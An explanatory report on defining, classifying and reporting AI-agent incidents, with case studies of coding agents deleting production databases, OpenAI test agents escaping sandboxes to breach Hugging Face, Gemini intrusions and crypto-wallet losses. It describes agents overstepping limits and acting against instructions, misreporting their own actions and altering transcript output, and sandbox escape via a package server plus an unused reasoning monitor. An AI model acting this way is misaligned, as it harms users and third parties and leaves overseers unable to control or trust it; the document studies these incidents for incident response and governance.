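# Classifying and Reporting AI-Agent Incidents That Cost Money or Damage Systems

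## What counts as an AI-agent incident

An AI-agent incident is an event in which a program directed by an AI model takes an action that causes harm or nearly does. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies management software to car-rental businesses. The agent worked inside the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Its task involved only a test copy of the software, according to *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. But the agent used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, which removed both the database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an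 entry in a news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Railway later helped PocketOS recover data.

Agents now run commands on live servers, send payments and reach other organisations' computers, so a model's bad choice can cause a loss within seconds. How the event is classified affects how the company repairs its systems, whether a public database lists the event, and whether the law requires a report to an authority. Classification is difficult because "incident" has several competing definitions and public accounts of these events often contain errors.

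### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), payments or web forms. NIST, the US standards agency, lists two necessary parts in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). These are at least one generative AI model and the surrounding software, called scaffolding, that gives the model its tools. The model reads the task and picks a tool. The scaffolding runs the tool and returns the output, which the model reads before picking again. This repeats until the task ends. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a personal assistant that sends and deletes mail, a browser agent that fills in forms and a wallet agent that signs transfers.

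What an agent's actions can do depends on its credentials and environment. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent logs in with. The environment is the computers, accounts and data its actions can reach. Engineers usually keep production, the live system users depend on, separate from staging, a test copy where mistakes do little harm. At PocketOS, the task was in staging, but the token also gave access to production.

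An agent's authority is what its credentials and permissions allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders. Wang and colleagues recount that the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. But the agent still held production credentials, so it had the authority, in this sense, to delete the database.

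Many products called "agents" do not fit this description. NIST limited its notice to systems whose actions make lasting changes outside the system, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to disregard marketing labels and to tag an event as involving an agent only when the evidence shows consequential, multi-step execution, not just access to tools. Other systems contain several coordinated agents, and the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for these. Whoever classifies an incident involving such a system also has to find out which agent took the harmful step.

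### Incident, hazard, near miss and realised harm

Realised harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, such as the PocketOS outage. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether a near miss is also an incident.

The OECD's definition is the narrow one. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

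- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss counts as harm to property. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms, but has not, is an AI hazard. Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses in this category.

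The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The harm need only be alleged because the database records what public sources claim and does not judge every claim itself. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system.

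These definitions give different results for a July 2025 event involving Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. An attacker inserted destructive instructions into the assistant's code, and the altered code went out in a public release before anyone detected and removed it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1158*, the instructions could have wiped users' local files and perhaps affected cloud resources. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "No customer resources were impacted". The AI Incident Database lists the event as an incident, but under the OECD's definition it is a hazard because nobody suffered harm.

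The OECD's own monitor nevertheless filed the Amazon Q case as an incident. Its entry, *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), says that no damage occurred but treats the potential for damage as sufficient, which contradicts the OECD's definition. The monitor's method probably explains the contradiction. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news coverage into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD does not independently verify the underlying reports. Applying the definition to the facts is therefore a better guide to the OECD's position than the monitor's label. The AI Incident Database's decision is also open to question. Under its current rule, Amazon Q qualifies only if something other than a built-in safeguard kept the commands from running, and the OECD's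 entry credits "safeguards" without saying what they were.

For the OECD, a "hazard" can be an event, but Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the word for a condition of the system that exists before anything has happened. In their sequence, a hazard becomes a "situation" once the system meets an external environment, and a situation can produce either a near miss or a harm event. They count only near misses and harm events as incidents. The PocketOS token was a hazard in Wei and Heim's sense before the agent used it.

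Demonstrations by researchers need to be classified separately from incidents that caused harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a user's data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes that event as a demonstrated capability because no source documented harm to a customer. It codes the Replit deletion as realised harm. Of the catalogue's 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. That share depends on what people publish, so it doesn't measure the risk of running an agent. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations make up 285 of the catalogue's 487 records, and only 5 of those 285 involve realised harm.

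People classifying incidents can avoid much of the dispute by counting near misses as agent incidents and recording separately whether any harm was realised. Anyone who needs the OECD's narrower set can then filter for it, which would be impossible if records were labelled only "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the line between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved questions.

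### Which harms are consequential

An agent incident is consequential when somebody loses money or when data, services or infrastructure are damaged. A near miss also counts if it could have caused either kind of harm. Broader definitions of AI incidents can also include discriminatory decisions, damaged reputations and psychological injury, but these need different measures of severity and often fall under different laws.

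Without a threshold, every software fault would count as an incident. Atherton and McGregor exclude routine downtime, even when thousands of users report it, unless the outage had a documented effect such as material financial loss or interrupted emergency care. The PocketOS outage meets this threshold because it disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS's software.

Unauthorised access is hard to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal. On July 28 the monitor's entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), classified the access as a form of harm to property. Three days later a second entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security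 Breaches* (2026), classified the events as a hazard, with "no indication of realized harm". The first classification is sounder, because the second entry's own summary records breaches at both companies, and a compromised account is a consequence for its owner even if no file is missing. The size of that consequence depends on what the agents saw or changed and what the clean-up cost.

### Who classifies, and what they need the label for

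The on-call engineer classifies an incident to decide how to respond. She needs to know within minutes whether the agent is still running, which credentials it holds, and how much of the damage can be undone, by whom and how fast. Alarms do not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A hurried repair in the first hour may destroy the logs of what the agent did, which limits what everyone else can establish later.

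A compliance officer has to work out which legal duties an event triggers. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", while California's SB 53 and New York's law use "critical safety incident". Each term has its own threshold, and an event can appear in every public database without meeting either. The officer therefore needs facts more than a label: who was harmed and how, when the company found out, and what role the company played. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses a system in its work. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor's maker supplied the agent built on it, and PocketOS used the agent.

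Database editors are outsiders who rely largely on news stories and company statements, and they want labels that let readers find and compare events. They spend much of their effort deciding where one event ends and another begins. Atherton and McGregor attach a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the existing record, so that one deletion is not counted as three incidents. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question how to count a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model.

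The label helps a regulator decide whether to investigate and, over many reports, see which failures repeat. Wei and Heim call these aims accountability and learning, and observe that one reporting system rarely serves both, since a company that expects a fine has reason not to volunteer a report. The same incentive encourages a company that classifies its own event to call it a near miss or a human error, and a regulator who receives the classification without the logs cannot check it.

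### The questions in order

These people want different things from a classification, but they need the same facts. Five questions establish those facts, and their order matters because each answer relies on the one before it.

1. Did the event happen as reported? Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted 2 records, and 7 remained unconfirmed. One of the contradicted stories held that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show; the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. An agent's description of its own actions is weak evidence too, since the Replit agent's statements about what it had done were partly wrong.

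2. Did the agent cause it? Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. That test shows that the system played a part, which is less than showing that the agent's own action did the damage. Kumar and colleagues draw the finer distinction: in 380 of their 487 records the agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on what the system had produced. They mark this assignment of roles as debatable in 113 of the 487 records, so "uncertain" has to be an available answer.

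3. By what mechanism? Here the classifier names a root cause, the condition whose removal would have prevented the harm. A deletion can come from a careless model, excessive authority or a misunderstood task, as Wang and colleagues point out, and each has its own remedy. The classifier also establishes whether there was an attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) separates safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders, and reporting differs between them. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker.

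4. How bad was it? The answer covers the money, data and service time lost, the people affected and the reversibility of the damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses 695 incidents, found cases among the more autonomous systems in which harm reached people who had never used the agent, and others in which nobody could undo the action. Estimates also move. The OECD's entry for PocketOS lists significant data loss, while the AI Incident Database's record includes Railway's help in recovering data, so any figure for severity needs a date beside it.

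5. Whom must the organisation tell, and by when? Each duty has a reporting clock, the time allowed between a set moment, such as discovery or classification, and the report to an authority. If the agent turns out not to have caused the harm, duties specific to AI may fall away, but a bank that lost money or a utility that lost service may still have to report under older rules. A clock that starts at discovery can also run out before the root cause is known. The organisation then files what it has established, marks the rest as provisional and corrects it later.

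## Deleted data, service outages and intrusions

The best-documented damage by AI agents comes from coding agents that deleted their users' live databases and from agents that broke into uninvolved companies while taking hacking tests. In most of these cases, the victim or the vendor has published a detailed account, which is better evidence of what the agent did and which credentials it used than a news summary is. These accounts still need checking against each other, because victims often write before the recovery is finished and vendors have a product to defend.

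### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for the SaaStr community. He was "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and letting the agent write and run the code. According to SaaStr, he had spent more than 100 hours over nine days on the app before the deletion.

The agent could change live data because Replit then gave each app a single database for both development and live use. SaaStr's team had assumed the development and live data were separate. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr says the agent was warned eleven times in capital letters. But Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent kept the same access.

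During the freeze, the agent ran destructive commands on the live database, deleting 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr says the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. Fortune (2025) traces that explanation to the agent's own reply when Lemkin questioned it, so the trigger is less certain than the deletion.

The agent also falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function would not work, which made the damage look worse than it was. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's replies deception, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the error without intent to deceive.

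Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune. Neither Fortune nor SaaStr says how long this took or whether any records stayed missing. SaaStr says the false replies nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged them.

Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that every app would get separate development and production databases, and that the agent would be confined to the development one by default. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to its documentation, and began work on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr judged that separate databases would have prevented the deletion. It was less satisfied with the planning mode, which lets a user keep talking to the agent during a freeze but does not enforce the freeze.

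### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev manages the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs courses in data engineering and related subjects. On the evening of February 26, he was moving the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He gave much of the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to his account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata.

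The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records the infrastructure it manages in a "state file". If the file is missing, Terraform treats existing servers and databases as if they did not exist. If someone supplies the wrong file, a command can act on the wrong servers.

Grigorev let the agent run Terraform commands without approving each one. Against the agent's advice, he had also put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. As a result, a command meant for the unlaunched website could affect the live platform.

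Grigorev had left the Terraform state file on his old computer, so Terraform started to build a second copy of everything. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed running "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this logical and let the command run.

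The command deleted the database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS also deleted the automatic backups, because the request was to delete everything. The platform was down for about 24 hours, while students in one course were working through the final modules.

Grigorev's AWS console listed the previous night's backup as an event but showed no backup that he could open. He upgraded his support plan to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff then found a copy that did not appear in his console and restored it about a day after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had rebuilt the rest of the infrastructure while he waited, so he could bring the platform back as soon as the data arrived.

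Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, although he notes that a command can switch it off again. He now keeps the state file in shared storage, so it won't be left behind if he changes laptops. He keeps additional backups outside Terraform's control, and each night an automatic job restores the latest backup to a fresh database and runs a query to check that it works. The nightly job addresses a failure unrelated to the agent, since Grigorev had never fully tested whether he could restore his backups.

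### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, company founder Jer Crane reports that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

To do this, the agent used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes. He blames Railway for issuing tokens that cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. But Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, and that this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens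 did not make the choice clear.

Crane's complaint is partly right. The project and workspace tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, but he mentions no limit on which operations they allow there. A project token would have restricted where the agent could act, but the agent might still have been able to delete data there.

The agent deleted the volume with one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could reverse them, but the API carried them out immediately without asking for confirmation. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but although it fits the known facts, it is no stronger evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's replies were.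 The safety rules quoted in the reply are better evidence, since Crane confirms that they match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The agent therefore had the authority to take a destructive action despite being instructed not to.

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with the data. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying for accounts that were missing from the restored database.

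The 30-hour outage in the OECD's entry may come from a misreading of Crane's post. He wrote that "30+ hours" after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were operating again on the old backup, with large gaps. Crane does not say when service resumed, so the length of the outage is uncertain.

Railway recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this on April 27, three days after the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all of its data back. The loss Crane's post describes was therefore temporary, but it still disrupted the rental firms that weekend.

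Railway changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make clearer what each token can do. Crane had asked for further safeguards, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself and backups stored separately from the data. The 48-hour delay gives a user time to reverse a deletion, but it does not stop an agent with a broad token from requesting one. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

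### Where the surviving data was

In all three deletions, the data was recovered because a copy survived on the vendor's systems. The cases differ in how far that copy was beyond the agent's reach. The evidence that it was out of reach is strongest for DataTalks.Club, where the deletion removed every backup Grigorev could see, and AWS restored one that he could not see and that an agent working with his access could not have deleted.

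The same explanation probably applies to PocketOS. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" regardless of customers' settings, and a customer's token presumably would not give access to them. But Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. He also writes that the deletion made ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the interface, so those may have survived too.

The Replit case is the least clear. The agent claimed to have destroyed earlier versions of the database, but the platform could still restore them. Nobody has shown that the agent could not have destroyed them.

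Ordinary backups did little to protect PocketOS or DataTalks.Club, because the action that deleted the data also deleted the backups. Anyone assessing such an incident should ask whether backups exist and who can delete them. The victims were at first too pessimistic about recovering their data. The agent initially told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, Grigorev prepared for permanent loss, and Crane restored a backup that was three months old. An entry made on the first day should treat the loss as provisional until the vendor has searched its own copies.

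### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In the three deletions, the agents used access that their users or vendors had given them. OpenAI's agents had no permission to access Hugging Face's systems and broke in.

Their task was ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Some of the tasks may have no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

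Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with other agents. They could install software through a package server inside OpenAI's network, and they exploited flaws in that server to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and collected more from Hugging Face's machines. The dates below come from OpenAI, except for the end of the Hugging Face intrusion, which comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

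| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity takes the package server out of service |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the server; agents set up a new message board |
| July 9 | An agent takes control of an application that a customer was running at Modal |
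| July 10 | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; a security alert starts OpenAI's investigation |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while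 OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face first misstated the duration and later corrected it, so older records may give one period in place of the other.

#### Why the agents attacked

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they assumed that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so the attack did not improve the score.

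In their written reasoning, many agents classed the attack as outside their task. One rejected running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents declined to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board as the attack gathered pace joined it. Anyone classifying the incident would find it hard to assign the harm to a single agent, because one found the credentials, another gained control of a server and hundreds more extended the access.

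Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. An incident record that lists only GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore misidentify the main cause.

#### What the intrusion damaged

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to OpenAI. They got administrator access to several server clusters and took credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud accounts. They also accessed a limited amount of private data, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

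OpenAI first stated that the stolen test solutions were in Hugging Face's "production database". SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's analysis, corrects this by citing Hugging Face's later reconstruction. Access restrictions kept the agents out of the main production database, but they reached an internal database with five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face owns the systems and its account is more specific, so any record of the incident should use it instead of OpenAI's.

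Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or applications. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. According to Forlini, one of the company's engineers told readers of the technical report that the agents had made every destructive cloud request as a "dry run", which simulates an action without carrying it out. The actual harm at Hugging Face was therefore unauthorised access, exposed data and the cost of the clean-up, rather than lost data.

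Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions. OpenAI found that its agents had entered four accounts, each on a different online service, during the incident. The agents used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI also found that agents had entered a few more accounts during other tests. Some early reports named Modal as a second victim, but Hugging Face later clarified that the agents had entered through a Modal customer's unsecured application, without compromising Modal's own infrastructure.

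OpenAI damaged its own systems too. The July 4 outage of the package server is the clearest loss of service in the affair, and the agents later gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or product availability.

#### Recovery and missed warnings

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution. Its staff used AI to help analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the days they would have expected. They first tried Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen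 credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

When Hugging Face first reported the intrusion, it could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know whose model the system used. An entry filed that week could reasonably have attributed the intrusion to a malicious attacker. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test on July 20, a week after Hugging Face stopped the agents.

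OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to the July 4 outage did not know how significant this was. They treated the outage as a security problem with the package server, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and allowed testing to resume. OpenAI has a monitoring system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the late-August version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the incident by then, so the estimate may overstate what the July version would have caught.

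#### How far the investigation supports these findings

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from July 7 to 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's repairs. Their report is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did and why, but the damage figures still come from statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

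The investigators also found that some transcripts were unreliable. In about 7% of those they evaluated, agents had made a tool's recorded output differ from what had happened. All the examples were small tests, and Greenblatt reports no sign that the agents altered the original transcripts. Even so, investigators of future incidents should compare an agent's transcript with logs that the agent could not have changed, such as the victim's own.

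#### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

OpenAI disabled and encrypted the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company is building more isolated sandboxes with tighter limits on internet access. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

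After the agents spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Gemini and Claude in other companies' systems

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, while Irregular, an outside security firm, was testing the model's hacking ability. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that an apparent error in the test's set-up gave the model access to the open internet. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, whereas Gemini seems to have met none. The two incidents therefore need different fixes, even though both began as hacking tests and ended in unauthorised access.

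Gemini got into some of the systems with publicly available credentials, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Kerns reports that the model retrieved no information. If that is right, the harm was smaller than at Hugging Face, but the intrusion still counts, and the model could have changed something without retrieving anything. Google says it informed the organisations and that the testing procedures have since changed.

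Kerns attributes the incident to human error. The reported misconfiguration supports that explanation of how the model got internet access, but it does not explain why the model then entered real companies' systems. A record should describe the two steps separately, because a correctly configured test would have prevented this intrusion without changing how the model behaves when it has internet access.

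*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the last AI companies to disclose such a lapse. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already found three cases in its own review. Kerns also counts Anthropic among the companies whose AI has hacked others. Anthropic's three cases are separate from Google's, which involved three companies, but database editors who work from headlines could easily merge them.

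### Power, transport and telecoms

There is no well-documented case of an AI agent damaging a power grid, transport network or telecoms network. The nearest examples are failures of commercial services that other businesses rely on, such as those of PocketOS's booking software and Amazon's cloud. Amazon blames its outage on human error rather than on its coding agent, Kiro.

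## Incidents in which agents lost or spent money

Direct financial losses make up a small part of the public record of agent incidents. Only 10 of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues judged suitable for replication happened in payments or trading, compared with 67 involving coding agents. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue has a field for the size of a financial loss, but they left it out of their analysis because too few records had usable data. Neither catalogue can therefore show what agents have cost in total.

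The cases differ in how the money was lost and what the agent contributed. Some agents made the mistake themselves, while others acted on an attacker's instructions. In a third group of cases, a thief broke into an account, and the agent's only connection to the loss was that it owned the account.

| How the money was lost | Case | Sum reported | Recovery | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
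| Irreversible transfer | Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | About $441,000 | None reported | Sent far more than it intended |
| Irreversible transfer | Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | $155,000 to $200,000 | About 80% | Followed an attacker's disguised instruction |
| Irreversible transfer | AIXBT, March 2025 | About $100,000 | None reported | Disputed; an attacker had entered its control panel |
| Unauthorised purchase | OpenAI's Operator, 2025 | $31.43 | None reported | Bought eggs when asked only to find them |
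| Runaway cloud bill | DN42 scan, May 2026 | $6,531.30 | $4,637.30 | Rented far more computing power than the task needed |

### Lobstar Wilde's transfer

A cryptocurrency transfer cannot be recalled the way a bank payment sometimes can. Once a wallet, which controls someone's cryptocurrency, has signed and sent a transfer, recovery depends on the recipient, public pressure or the police, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

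Lobstar Wilde was an experimental trading agent built by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. In February 2026 he gave it a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and the goal of turning that into $1 million. He also gave it an account on the social network X. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help.

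One user asked the agent for 4 SOL, saying that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent tried to send tokens worth about $300 to $320, but sent its entire holding of about 53 million tokens. The user's story may have been false, but he had asked for far less than he received, so the size of the transfer was the agent's own error.

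Pash traced the error to a crash in the agent's previous session. The name of a tool was too long, and the resulting crash stopped the software from saving what the agent had learned in that conversation. After the restart, the agent still had its long-term notes but had lost all information about the 5% allocation. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

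Wang and colleagues tested a different explanation. Their replication gives a token amount in a different unit, so an agent can confuse a small payment with a large one. A small, older model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the overpayment, but GPT-5.6-luna did not in any of 60 repeated sessions. They conclude that current models no longer make this mistake. Their conclusion applies only to confusion over units, whereas Pash describes an agent that lost its memory of what it owned, which could also happen to a newer model. A limit on the size of each transfer, enforced outside the model, would have contained the loss under either explanation.

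Some traders suspected that the transfer was a publicity stunt. Blockchain records show that the tokens moved and that the recipient sold them, but not whether the transfer was a mistake. To determine that, anyone classifying the incident has to rely on Pash's account or obtain the agent's logs.

### Nominal, realised and net loss

The Lobstar Wilde transfer can be valued in several ways. The nominal value is the quantity of assets multiplied by their market price at the time of the transfer. The realised value is what the recipient got for them. The net loss is how much worse off the victim was, after any recovery, than if the error had not happened.

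At the time of the transfer, the tokens were nominally worth about $441,000, or roughly 0.8 cents each. In a post quoted by ForkLog, the agent put the loss at "a quarter million dollars". It also gave the intended gift as four dollars, which conflicts with SolanaFloor's estimate of at least $300, so the post is a poor source for either amount.

The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes and reportedly received around $40,000, 9% of their nominal value. A market price applies only to the next small trade, so someone who sells a large holding quickly has to accept lower and lower offers. SolanaFloor considers this the likely reason for the gap. Talos' *State of the Network* describes the same effect in a much larger trade, in which a user swapped $50.4 million of one cryptocurrency for another and received tokens worth $36,000 because the market had too little liquidity for that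 size of trade.

Pash's net loss is harder to determine. He had paid nothing for the 5% allocation, so his out-of-pocket cost was little more than the small purchase the agent had just made. But he also lost the chance to sell the tokens. The $40,000 the recipient got for them is the best evidence of what a quick sale would have fetched that day, although a patient seller might have got more. Even after subtracting the few hundred dollars the agent meant to give away, a reasonable estimate of the net loss is about $40,000. A record that gives only the nominal value overstates this loss about elevenfold.

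Later prices are a bad guide to the size of the loss. The same tokens were worth almost $550,000 when SolanaFloor published its article, partly because attention to the mistake had pushed up the price. The attention also led to trades in LOBSTAR that generated fees for the agent's wallet, and by the end of the weekend its balance had reportedly passed $300,000. Counting all of that income against the loss would turn the incident into a profit. It is better to record the income separately, because the tokens were never recovered and nobody knows what the wallet would have earned without the mistake.

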